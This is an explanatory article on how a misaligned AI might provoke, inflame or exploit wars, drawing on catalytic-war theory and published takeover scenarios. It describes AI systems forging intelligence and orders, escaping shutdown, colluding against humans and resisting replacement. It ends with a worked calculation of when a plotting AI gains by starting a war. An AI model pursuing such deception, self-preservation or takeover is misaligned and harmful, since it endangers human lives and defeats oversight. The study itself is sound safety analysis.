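# Misaligned AI Provoking, Inflaming or Exploiting Human Wars

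## What would it mean for an AI system to provoke, inflame or exploit a war?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Researchers who study advanced AI have described several ways such a system could cause large-scale harm, including through human war. The system might provoke a war between two states, make an existing war worse, or choose to escape its developers' control during a war. The war could be a civil war or an international one, which the University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* defines as large-scale armed conflict between the forces of two or more states. There is no known case of an AI system deliberately starting either kind. The evidence therefore comes mostly from related cases, such as human forgeries, staged attacks, false alarms and tests of AI models in simulated crises, and is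 stronger the more closely a case resembles what a misaligned AI might do.

An AI system can be misaligned without being malicious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how misalignment could arise. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that the trainers like. The rewards only approximate what the trainers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect them. Rewards also shape a system's behaviour without determining its goals, so a system with goals quite different from the trainers' could behave well in training and badly afterwards. Harm to people may then be a side effect, as in Stephen Hawking's comparison, quoted in the paper, with the builders of a hydroelectric project who flood an anthill without hating ants. A misaligned AI could likewise use a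 war for its own goals without favouring either side.

### Three acts

Provoking a war means causing one that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours are in a stand-off, and an AI system plants a forged order in one side's intelligence feed. The order seems to show the other side preparing to launch, so the deceived government strikes first.

Inflaming a war means making an existing war longer, wider or more brutal. Suppose a border war is winding down and one side offers a ceasefire. An AI system that summarises diplomatic messages for the other side leaves out the offer and inserts a false report of a massacre.

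Exploiting a war means taking advantage of one that the system did not cause. For example, a war might break out over an old territorial dispute, and the engineers who oversee an AI system might leave for military work. The system could then take advantage of the thin staffing to copy itself to computers outside its developer's reach. Rendall and colleagues describe a bolder possibility, raised by the researcher Lukas Gloor, in which the system sends its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose and promises to help them dominate the world. A government that is losing a war could fit that description.

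Provoking, inflaming and exploiting a war can be hard to tell apart. If a government has already decided on war and lacks only an incident to use as a public pretext, a forged attack may change little besides the date the war starts. Exploiting a war is much easier for an AI system than provoking one, because the system doesn't need to deceive anyone about the enemy.

### Catalytic war

Part of this idea long predates concerns about AI. Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war between two powers that a third party brings about. The metaphor comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction without being changed itself.

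The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1960), in the journal *Daedalus*, listed five ways a nuclear war might start, from most to least likely by his rough estimate: accident, games of commitment such as "Chicken", calculation, escalation and catalytic war. In the usual version of catalytic war, a power that ranks third, fourth or fifth in the world arranges for the top two to knock each other out. Kahn doubted this would happen because the plotter would run enormous risks, and because the United States and the Soviet Union would probably adopt slow-reacting systems with "a lot of stops in them" before all-out war.

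Kahn thought another version was much likelier, in which a desperate country sees a bigger war as the only way out of its troubles. In his example, India is losing to China and tries to induce the United States to strike China and Russia. Kahn also suggested a wider definition of catalytic war that includes any use of military or diplomatic power to draw in larger nations or widen a conflict. By that definition, the First World War was a catalytic war set off by Serbia and Austria. The wider definition covers provoking and inflaming a war, but still leaves out exploiting one.

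Kahn's first reason for doubt would still apply to an AI system, though in a different form. The system has no cities to lose, but it needs chips and electricity, and war can destroy the supply of both.

Kobe (1962) devoted an article to the idea, *A theory of catalytic war*, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, revived it while acknowledging that many had come to consider it unworkable. Johnson argues that a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon because it can corrupt the information on which nuclear-armed states act, and that AI makes this easier. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson describes a "double-sided" attack, in which the third party hits both states and each blames the other. In another scenario from the essay, hired hackers leak a deepfake, an AI-made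 imitation of a real person or event, into a state's intelligence systems. The video shows a rival's commanders planning a first strike.

Johnson concedes that such plots can fail. Automated defences might expose the fake, or the accused state might reassure its rival through a back channel. All the culprits in Johnson's scenarios are human, whereas in later scenarios, such as Joshua Clymer's takeover story and *AI 2027*, the AI system itself does the scheming. Johnson's work is evidence about how vulnerable states are to such plots, but not about whether an AI system would choose to carry one out.

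### Accidents, decisions and time to check

Shortly before Kahn, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) had discussed Kahn's second reason for doubt, the stops, more fully in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. The paper begins with the popular fears of the day: a meteor that looks like a missile on radar, a deranged officer, a petty dictator with a bomb. Schelling wrote of "mischief by a third party" and did not use the term "catalytic war".

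Schelling thought novelists had worked harder than analysts to understand how such events might lead to war. He especially admired Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, in which an American bomber general tries to commit the country to a war he believes is inevitable. The general is a closer analogy than Kahn's ambitious third power for an AI system with a trusted place in a chain of command, because he subverts the command system from inside.

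The essay's central claim is that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm or a deception can trigger a decision, but somebody still has to make it, based on what they believe at that moment. Governments therefore have to both prevent accidents and make sure that those that do happen don't rush anyone into war.

A stampede is possible because there is an advantage in striking first. A leader who sees signs of an attack can strike, which makes war certain but on better terms, or wait, which may avoid war or may let the enemy strike first. This choice can be written as a formula, though Schelling did not write one. Let F be the loss from a war that the leader starts, S the larger loss from a war that the enemy starts, and p the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack if the leader waits. If peace counts as zero loss, striking first looks better when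 F < pS, or equivalently when p > F/S.

If F is 60 and S is 100, a leader who is more than 60% sure that an enemy attack is imminent has a reason to pre-empt it by striking first. A forged message works by raising p, the leader's estimate of that probability. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which raises p further even if the forger does nothing more.

Forces that can survive a first strike change the fraction. If a country keeps its missiles in submarines or hardened silos, absorbing the first blow leaves it only a little worse off than delivering it. If S falls from 100 to 63, the leader would have to be about 95% sure. The leader can also spend several minutes finding out whether the country faces an attack, an accident or deliberate interference, because its forces will still exist in an hour. Its enemy knows this and so has less reason to panic.

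Schelling contrasted this with a force that must launch within 15 minutes of a warning to escape destruction. Its owner must either trust the warning and risk starting a war by mistake, or wait and risk losing the means to retaliate. Kahn reasoned the same way in *On Thermonuclear War*. In the extracts in Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, he warns that when both sides are vulnerable, even a minor crisis could start a war.

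Goldstein and Miller found less comfort in having minutes to respond. They observed in *Accidental War* that governments once had weeks to bluff, negotiate and back down before fighting began, and that the nuclear age cut this to less than 15 minutes. Missiles that can survive a first strike do not restore those weeks. Leaders may also be more vulnerable to attack than submarines, and in Johnson's deepfake scenario, fear of a strike on the leadership helps drive the escalation.

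Schelling's claim would be somewhat weaker if governments let machines make the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear launch, and that AI instead makes people more likely to choose war, through arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. On that view, an AI system seeking a nuclear war would have to bring it about by influencing what people believe.

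### Whose intention?

Conflict induction here means an AI system deliberately causing a war or civil violence between other parties. AI could also contribute to a war without such intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sorts the possibilities partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In a mistake, the system does not know that it is causing harm, as when radar software identifies geese as bombers. In misuse, a person directs the harm, as when an officer who wants a war tells an obedient model to forge the evidence for one. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and conflict induction belongs in this category. The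 paper uses "knowingly" loosely, to include even an "instinctive" bias learned in training.

Other classifications divide the risks differently. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine states that program red lines into their drone fleets. One violation triggers an automatic response, which crosses another red line, and the fighting spreads worldwide. This would probably be a structural risk under Shah and colleagues' scheme. Critch and Tsimerman attribute it to the intent of states, because they look for any intent to kill behind the event. It is not conflict induction under either scheme, because no AI system in the scenario sets out to cause a war.

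The distinction matters for prevention because better testing helps against mistakes but does little against a person who wants a war. A model that reliably follows instructions will follow that person's too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Real cases could also combine AI misalignment with human malice. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it escape, and a general who already wants a war would be just as useful a recruit. The targeted government might be unable to tell whether a person or an AI was behind the plot, because a forged intercept looks the same whoever made it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that traditional defence planning concentrates on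 human opponents. The government would therefore probably suspect a human rival first, which would help a plotter trying to start a war.

### A few officials or millions of people

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive campaign to change what an audience believes or does. Taken literally, this definition includes a forged intercept that reaches only six officials, but a typical influence operation targets a mass public and differs in most respects from conflict induction between states.

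| | Ordinary influence operation | Conflict induction between states |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A government, party or other human group | A misaligned AI, perhaps with human helpers who do not know its purpose |
| Target audience | A large public, or groups within it | A few leaders, commanders and intelligence analysts |
| Aim | A shift in opinion, votes or morale | A decision to use force |
| Time scale | Months or years | Minutes to days, usually in a crisis |
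| Test of success | Lasting change across many people | One order, before anyone exposes the deception |

Measurements of how well AI persuades the public are weak evidence about whether it could start a war between states. A campaign could persuade millions of people over several months without changing policy, whereas deceiving six officials for three hours may be enough to start a war if they order an attack before they discover the deception. Debunking a rumour a week late still limits its effect on an election, but it is too late to stop a missile strike that the rumour has already caused.

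*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions both audiences when it describes a rogue AI "covertly influencing global leaders and public opinion". The two can overlap, as in another of Johnson's scenarios, where the plotter floods social media with false satellite images of moving missile launchers and the images reach the military command that way. The main exception to the table is civil violence, in which the public may do the fighting.

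### The chain a plot must complete

To provoke a war and gain from it, an AI system would need eight things to go right.

1. Access: the system reaches the channels, data or people on which the plot depends.
2. Fabrication: it produces a forgery, or stages an event, good enough for the intended audience.
3. Delivery: the false evidence gets to someone with influence over the decision, preferably through a source they trust.
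4. Belief: that person accepts it, or at least takes it seriously enough to act.
5. Survival of checks: the belief outlasts authentication, which tests whether a message comes from the office it claims to come from, and verification, which tests whether its contents are true.
6. Decision: someone with the authority to use force orders it.
7. Escalation: the other side hits back, and the exchange grows into a war instead of ending in an apology or a ceasefire.
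8. Benefit: the war leaves the system better placed to pursue its goals.

Johnson's Modern War Institute essay recounts an incident in which a chain broke partway. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. A single web page had been enough for fabrication, delivery and some degree of belief. Israel's defence ministry then called the report fictitious, and the matter went no further. Because the minister only tweeted, the episode is better evidence about belief than about later steps, such as a launch order.

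Checks against a misaligned AI offer less protection if that AI runs them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system inside a nuclear command chain that appears to follow protocol perfectly. While it processes a launch order, it displays logs of secure authentications and live confirmations from an ally's command system. An officer who relied on that display would be relying on the AI to verify its own conduct.

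Any single plot is less likely to succeed because it needs so many steps. If each step had an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones had worked, the whole plot would succeed about 17% of the time. At 50% a step, it would succeed about 0.4% of the time. These numbers are only illustrations, and they could be too low for two reasons. A system deployed inside a military network might secure access, delivery and the defeat of checks all at once, and a system that escaped notice could try again. A clumsy failure, however, would make later attempts harder by putting both governments on guard.

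A system can inflame a war without influencing the first decision to fight, and it can exploit one without most of the links in the chain. Benefit differs from the other links because people suffer from the war whether or not the system gains. A system that misjudged its own interests could still start a war.

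## How do published scenarios describe it?

Most published accounts of an AI system provoking a war are fiction or thought experiments, so they are poor evidence of how likely this is to happen. They are more useful for seeing which steps an author can work out in detail and which they have to assume.

### Early versions

In July 2017, Elon Musk warned a meeting of American state governors that AI could start a war with fake news, spoofed email accounts and fake press releases (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). In his example, a system uses hacking and disinformation to trigger a war in order to boost investments in the defence industry. The system's goal is financial, and does not involve harming humanity for its own sake or taking over.

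*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) gives the system a motive closer to self-preservation. Its main concern is "young AI", which is somewhat more capable than people but which its owners could still switch off. If its developers have confined it, such a system might stage a nuclear war so that they release it in the hope that it will help them. It might also avoid the need for a war by falsely predicting a disaster and asking to be freed to prevent it.

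The main danger to an escaped AI system is other AI systems. Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that about 100 teams were trying to build general AI and would succeed at even intervals over two years, or about one every seven days. A system with a week's lead has little time to grow strong, so it might provoke a nuclear war to stop the other teams.

This argument depends on the guess about the number of teams. With five serious teams instead of 100, the average gap would be nearly five months, and the system would have much less reason to hurry. Turchin and Denkenberger also listed provoking a nuclear war among the "relatively simple means" available to a young AI, but did not explain how it would do so.

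### A war over Taiwan

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tells a fictional story of how an AI system called U3 sets the United States and China against each other in mid-2026. That date has passed without any such war. Clymer presents the story as a nightmare, not a prediction, and describes the guesses behind its later chapters as "probably wildly off".

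By the time the plot begins, U3 has secretly taken over its developer's computers and spread to data centres in several other countries. It is preparing an attack on humanity, but the surviving armed forces could destroy its bases afterwards, so it aims to have the two strongest militaries use up their weapons on each other first.

U3 starts in Zhongnanhai, the Chinese leadership's compound in Beijing. An assistant there opens a message saying that a senior party member needs a memo for an invasion of Taiwan in three months, and that the assistant should leave it in a certain office. The assistant prepares the memo, and a CIA informant picks it up. The request was false, but almost everything else about the memo would hold up if checked, because a real official wrote it in a real government building and the CIA's own source delivered it. U3 adds further hints through hacked messaging apps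 and blackmailed aides, and after several weeks the CIA is confident that an invasion is coming.

Meanwhile, U3 feeds the Chinese leadership a warning that the United States is planning a pre-emptive strike on China's AI supply chains. The leaders believe it partly because the United States has been moving forces into the Pacific and making more munitions. The story implies that these preparations are a response to the first lie. This is a spiral, in which each side's defensive steps look aggressive to the other and prompt it to respond in kind. Once the spiral starts, each government's real actions give the other evidence of hostile intent, so U3 needs to forge less of it.

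For its last lie, U3 calls an American warship off Taiwan in the voice of a military commander, reports that Chinese landing craft are on their way, and orders a strike on a base on Chinese soil. The officer who takes the call checks the authentication codes, finds that they match, and approves the strike.

As Schelling argued, a war still needs a decision. The president learns of the strike afterwards and could still disown it. But the president is unwilling to admit a mistake to voters, and privately tells members of Congress that this is a chance to set China back and that the invasion would have led to war anyway. Congress authorises the use of force. The forged order causes the strike, and the forged invasion plan gives the president a reason not to apologise for it. If the system had forged only the order, it might have caused only a diplomatic crisis.

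Within two weeks both countries have fired most of their conventional long-range missiles, and their navies and air bases are badly worn down. U3 had hoped for a full nuclear war but doesn't get one, because national security officials are suspicious of how the fighting began. The war still partly serves U3's purpose, because when the two governments later realise they have a common enemy, they have few conventional missiles left to fire at its bases. They still have their nuclear missiles, and they launch some at Russia, which has by then surrendered to U3.

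### Fear without a war

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI system despite signs that it is misaligned. The system's successor, Agent-5, is on the way to becoming a trusted adviser to most senior American officials by the end of 2027.

Agent-5 considers a coup at that point and decides against it. It could "push things to the breaking point to generate a pretext", but this would be "risky", because people could probably still shut it down. It would also lose almost nothing by waiting a few years, because it expects to gain so much from colonising space.

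In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI called Agent-5 convinces the American military in 2028 that China is using its own AI to build terrifying weapons and prepare for a nuclear first strike. Agent-5 promises to provide weapons within months that can counter China's. China's AI makes the same argument to Beijing about the United States. American commanders had been uneasy about removing people from military decisions, but under this pressure they speed up Agent-5's deployment. Both governments also set up special economic zones in which AI directs the factories and few regulations apply. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open how much of the original warning was false. By 2029 much of it is true, because each country has armed itself against the other.

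By then, the two AI systems have secretly agreed to support each other against humans. They propose a treaty under which a new system, designed to care about both countries, will replace them both. The new system actually serves the two AIs that designed it, which "didn't want to have to fight each other". People hand over control believing that the treaty has saved them from a war, whereas the decisive lie in Clymer's story starts one.

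This plan is weakest between the arms race and the treaty. Frightened governments with new weapons may start a war that nobody wants, and a war set off by a false alarm in 2028 could have wrecked the factories the AI systems were trying to gain. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the two systems can frighten both governments enough to win power from them without frightening either into striking first. This is more plausible when the systems advise both governments than when a system advises only one.

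### A scenario from 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, later published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which AI systems profit from fear and then try to start a war. A misaligned American system called Agent-4 escapes before the US government shuts it down, then offers its services to dozens of foreign governments. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance.

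More than a dozen countries begin to use Agent-4, including Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan. Agent-4 and a Chinese system, Deep-2, run tens of thousands of fake online accounts that spread hostility to the United States. Agent-4 also helps hackers, terrorists and organised criminals so that governments will turn to it for policing and cyberdefence. When war seems almost certain, many of these governments put Agent-4 in charge of targeting for drones and cruise missiles.

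Even so, the two systems estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and much of that chance depends on turning people against each other. They also expect a rival American system, Elara-3, to overtake them soon, so they decide to push for a wider conflict while they can.

In December 2027 an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the attack a defence against American AI development, and Russia and China warn that a nuclear response could be justified if that development continues. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and then stops. Elara-3, which is aligned in this story, has advised making a deal, partly because the systems behind the threats do not fear retaliation as human leaders do. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't push the escalation far enough and bargain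 for a share of outer space instead.

Veld chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to model, and considered a world war plausible too, so the ending is not evidence that restraint defeats such a plot. In a comment published with the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo found the events a little too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the tabletop exercises the group runs. Kokotajlo added that a third world war might have broken out instead.

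### When people do the plotting

The scenario closest to a classic false flag, a hostile act staged so that someone else is blamed, has human culprits. It comes from Critch and Tsimerman, who sort extinction scenarios by who intends to kill: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or AI systems. Their example for institutions begins when an authoritarian state's spy drones approach a robotics company's facilities. The company destroys the drones and, without permission, attacks drone facilities in the foreign country. Its own government sends in law enforcement.

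The company's executives, fearing for their lives and freedom, secretly launch a cyberattack on that government, hoping to distract it and make it more willing to attack the foreign state. The government traces the attack to the company and responds with military force. Robotics companies elsewhere fear the same treatment, and several civil wars follow.

Critch and Tsimerman do not explain how the government finds the culprit, although the outcome depends on it. *Infinite Potential*, from the research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants planned the American response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, which suggests that blaming the wrong culprit could lead to the wrong response. The participants faced no real attack, but the exercise is a more direct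 test of human reactions than a story by a single author.

In an example by Critch and Tsimerman, two AI systems announce that they have taken control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A large minority of people accept them as a government, most do not, and the two groups fight a global war. The takeover involves deception, but the AI systems do not plot to make humans fight. The war does not depend on forged evidence, because people are divided over a real event.

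### What the authors take for granted

| Scenario | What the plotter fabricates | Whom it deceives | War, or fear of war? | Main step left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's example, in Morris | News, emails and press releases | Unspecified | War | How false news leads to fighting |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | A staged war or a false prediction of disaster | The system's operators, and perhaps nuclear-armed states | Either | How the system provokes a nuclear war |
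| Clymer | A request for a memo, a warning and an order | The CIA, Chinese leaders and a ship's officer | War, preferably nuclear | How the system gets the authentication codes |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Alarming claims about weapons, then a sham treaty | Both governments and their militaries | Fear | How the arms race avoids an accidental war |
| AI Futures Project | A false account of its shutdown, and fake online accounts | Foreign leaders and publics | Fear, then war | How the systems bring about Iran's attack |
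| Critch and Tsimerman, on the company | A cyberattack with a hidden author | The company's own government | Conflict with a foreign state | How the government traces the attack |

Several of the gaps are about access, and the scenarios tend to fill them by making the system vastly more capable than any person. Clymer interrupts the story to complain about this "superintelligence of the gaps", but a few pages later U3 breaks into American military communications because the task is "easy enough" for it. A reader who doubts that any system could be so capable has little reason to accept those steps.

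The human reactions have firmer support because they do not depend on how capable the system is. Leaders have covered up mistakes, and generals have accepted risky weapons because they believed a rival was building them. Clymer compares the president's speech in the story with the American case for invading Iraq, which relied on claims about weapons that nobody found.

Agreement between the scenarios is weak evidence, because they are not independent. Clymer thanks two *AI 2027* authors for conversations that inspired his story, and Veld worked with two of its authors. Turchin and Denkenberger cite Musk's remarks. Their disagreement about whether the system should want a war at all is more striking, given how much these writers have in common. In Clymer's story, U3 runs partly in Chinese data centres and starts a war that blows up data centres in China, but Clymer never treats this as a loss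 for U3. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gets its factories and its military role without any fighting.

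## Would a war among humans serve a misaligned AI's goals?

Clymer's story and *AI 2027* disagree about whether a misaligned system should want a war, but both assume that it wants power. The usual argument for that assumption is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few means are useful for very many different goals. These means include staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping options open. For example, an AI system that proves theorems and one that sells shoes both need to stay switched on to achieve their goals.

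### From useful to worth a war

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims in the best-known statement of instrumental convergence, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first is that certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. The second, stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue those things. This doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Most people could use more money, for example, but many wouldn't rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it.

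Fears of catastrophe depend on a further claim, that many AI systems would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. Thorstad finds the leading arguments for this claim unconvincing. Similarly, a system would plot a war to gain power only if it cared enough about power, and little enough about the people killed, to accept the war. War must also be a good way to get power, which instrumental convergence alone can't establish.

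In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the idea by asking what one could predict about an agent without knowing its final goals. The model gives the agent a random utility function, which assigns a score to every possible outcome, without favouring any outcome over another. A means is convergent if an agent with random goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. Power meets this definition, but one often cannot rank two particular options by power without knowing the agent's goals.

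A war would close off some of a misaligned AI's options by destroying chip factories and power stations, and open others by weakening armies. No general fact about power settles which effect matters more, so it seems unclear whether an AI seeking power would do better to start a war or wait. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. U3, the AI in Clymer's scenario, has such a chance, unlike a system confined to one company's servers.

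A misaligned AI more clearly has a motive to avoid shutdown than to seek power in general. The philosopher Gallow has argued that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards seeking power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that shutdown is a special case, because any goal that takes time to achieve suffers if people stop the system early. The paper concedes that this establishes an incentive but doesn't predict what the system will do, since the incentive could be small. Even a large incentive might not lead to war, because war would take a lot of resources just to avoid shutdown.

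### What a war might offer

A war among humans could help a misaligned AI by weakening the forces that could resist a takeover. A missile exchange like the one in Clymer's story would be much more useful to a system that expects to fight armies soon than to one still inside its developer's data centre, where the immediate threat is an engineer who can revoke its access. Long wars also build armies up. The United States came out of the Second World War with far larger armed forces than it had before, so a system that provoked a war to weaken its opponents would have to act before their factories replaced the losses.

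War would also absorb the attention of leaders and security officials. But some of that attention would go to hunting for spies, sabotage and intruders in government networks, and an AI system copying itself to outside computers would look a lot like an intruder.

A better reason is that war makes it harder for governments to act together. If a system had copies in several countries, their governments might all have to switch off machines at about the same time, and trust each other's evidence that this was necessary. Governments at war with each other would struggle to do that. But they might manage it if they came to see the system as the greater danger. Britain and the Soviet Union were on poor terms until Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and became allies within weeks. The system therefore benefits only while the governments are unaware of it.

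Armed forces may also adopt AI faster and give it more authority during a war, but they don't need a war to start doing so. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion cloud-computing programme for the American military, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). The programme began before the Iran war. In *AI 2027*, fear of an attack is enough to speed up military adoption.

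Finally, a war gives a misaligned AI someone else to blame. If a power grid fails or files vanish from a laboratory during a war, officials will probably suspect the enemy. Any war may provide this cover, along with distracted leaders and hasty purchases of military AI, no matter who started it. A system that would benefit from these conditions can therefore wait for people to start a war themselves, as they did in 2026. It would have a reason to provoke a war only if it needed a particular one, such as a war between the only two countries capable of stopping it, or needed one by a particular date.

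### Data centres as targets

A war might destroy the computing an AI system needs, though this was mostly speculation until recently. Three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards launched drones at Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) described this as the first deliberate military attack on private companies' data centres.

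CNN reported that by early August, Iran and the United States had hit at least five data centres in the Gulf region, including one of Iran's own. Iran had published a list of 29 technology sites it planned to strike, some belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It hit Amazon's Bahrain site again in July.

Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the drones damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from firefighting caused further harm. About six months after the first strikes, Amazon's cloud business announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had nevertheless resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

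These attacks are fairly direct evidence of what war can do to an AI system's hardware, though they don't show whether a system would avoid war for that reason. A system with copies on other continents would have survived, as most of Amazon's customers did. But a backup preserves only the files, and the system would still need spare chips to run on. A war between the United States and China could also do far more damage than the loss of several sites in the Gulf. The war Clymer describes begins over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

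A misaligned AI couldn't count on the number of data centres, or on their construction, to protect it in a war. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that, as of late 2025, companies were building or planning nearly 3,000 new data centres in the United States. That is a lot to destroy, but an insurance executive told CNN that little can be done to harden such buildings against bombs and drones. Some of the largest projects also put a great deal of computing in one place, such as a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that, according to Fortune (2026), would be the largest AI facility outside the United States.

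Military work makes data centres more likely to be attacked. Iran justified its July strike by citing the cloud services Amazon provides for American military intelligence. If a war persuaded a government to run more of its operations on an AI system, the enemy would have more reason to bomb that system's data centres.

Governments might also seize scarce computing on their own territory for the war effort, or post guards and inspectors at the sites that survived. Either would make discovery more likely for a system that was secretly using part of a commercial data centre, because more people would want to know what the machines were doing.

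The attacks may eventually make computing harder to destroy. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* in Tom's Hardware. Some companies hope to put data centres in orbit, although an executive quoted by Axios warned that those would need defending too. Any shelter that works would also protect a misaligned AI, removing one of its reasons to avoid a war.

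### Nuclear war and the people who keep the power on

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND examined whether an AI system could kill everyone, but did not consider whether it would try. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* finds no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. Vermeer writes that if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries, the war would be a cataclysm, but people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach them all. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and fires in the most fuel-dense areas would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the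 dinosaurs.

The study leaves more room for an AI system to cause nuclear use. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* summarises the three routes it considered: a government might put AI into its chain of nuclear decisions, an AI system might gain control of part of that chain without permission, or a system might deceive the people who decide. The deception could involve "soft" disinformation about an adversary's intentions, or "hard" disinformation such as manipulated technical signals. This third route is conflict induction, which the finding about extinction doesn't rule out.

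A misaligned system may not need to cause human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND that the loss of human control matters most. People would probably never regain control, so the system could carry out the rest of its plans at any pace. On this view, a war would only have to weaken people enough for the system to take over.

The war would also have to leave enough people alive and at work to keep the AI running. RAND's hypothetical AI needs four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Today's AI systems lack the last of these, since people mine the fuel, repair the power lines and replace the chips. An AI that still depended on people would want a war large enough to exhaust the armed forces but small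 enough to spare the technicians, and no one knows how to control the size of a war that precisely. U3 wanted a full nuclear war and got a conventional one, and the opposite could just as easily happen to a system that wanted a conventional war.

If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to a book that warns against building superintelligence, implies a similar difficulty. It argues that a superintelligent AI would prefer plans in which other agents make few or no important decisions, because such plans are more reliable. A provoked war depends on important decisions by presidents, generals, allies and frightened crews, any of whom may do something unexpected.

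The supplement expects such a system to take away people's ability to interfere with it, including their ability to set off nuclear weapons near its equipment, but lists this after several quieter steps. The system would first place copies of itself where nobody would look, such as in a solar-powered trailer in a desert, and hire people for small tasks that wouldn't raise suspicion. It would then build its own factories and power supplies. Until it had finished, it would have a strong reason to hide anything that might make a government intervene. Provoking a war would put that secrecy at risk.

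### Patience against a plot

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the danger of discovery. Suppose a misaligned system that waits quietly has a 0.60 probability of eventually achieving its goals. If it provokes a war and nobody finds out, the probability rises to 0.75. If people detect the plot, it falls to 0.10, because the governments it tried to set against each other now have a common enemy and a reason to search their computers.

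With a 30% chance of detection, the war plan succeeds with probability

0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.555.

Waiting is better, at 0.60. The two plans are equally good when the chance of detection is (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.75 − 0.10), or about 23%. The war plan has to be stealthy because discovery would leave the system 0.50 worse off than waiting, while success would leave it only 0.15 better off.

Changing the assumptions can reverse the answer. The table keeps the probability after detection at 0.10 throughout.

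| Invented case | Patience | Undetected plot | War is better if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.60 | 0.75 | 23% |
| Developer is about to replace the system | 0.20 | 0.75 | 85% |
| A stronger rival AI is on the way | 0.40 | 0.75 | 54% |
| The system's hardware would survive a war | 0.60 | 0.85 | 33% |
| A war would probably wreck much of the hardware | 0.60 | 0.55 | Never |
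| Half of undetected plots fail to start a war | 0.60 | 0.675 | 13% |

Imminent replacement makes the largest difference, because a system with little to lose can risk a plan that will probably fail. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* similarly argues that a new AI system would want to stop people from building rivals, and might have to act before it is ready because it doesn't control when they will finish. This resembles Turchin and Denkenberger's argument about a system with only a week's lead.

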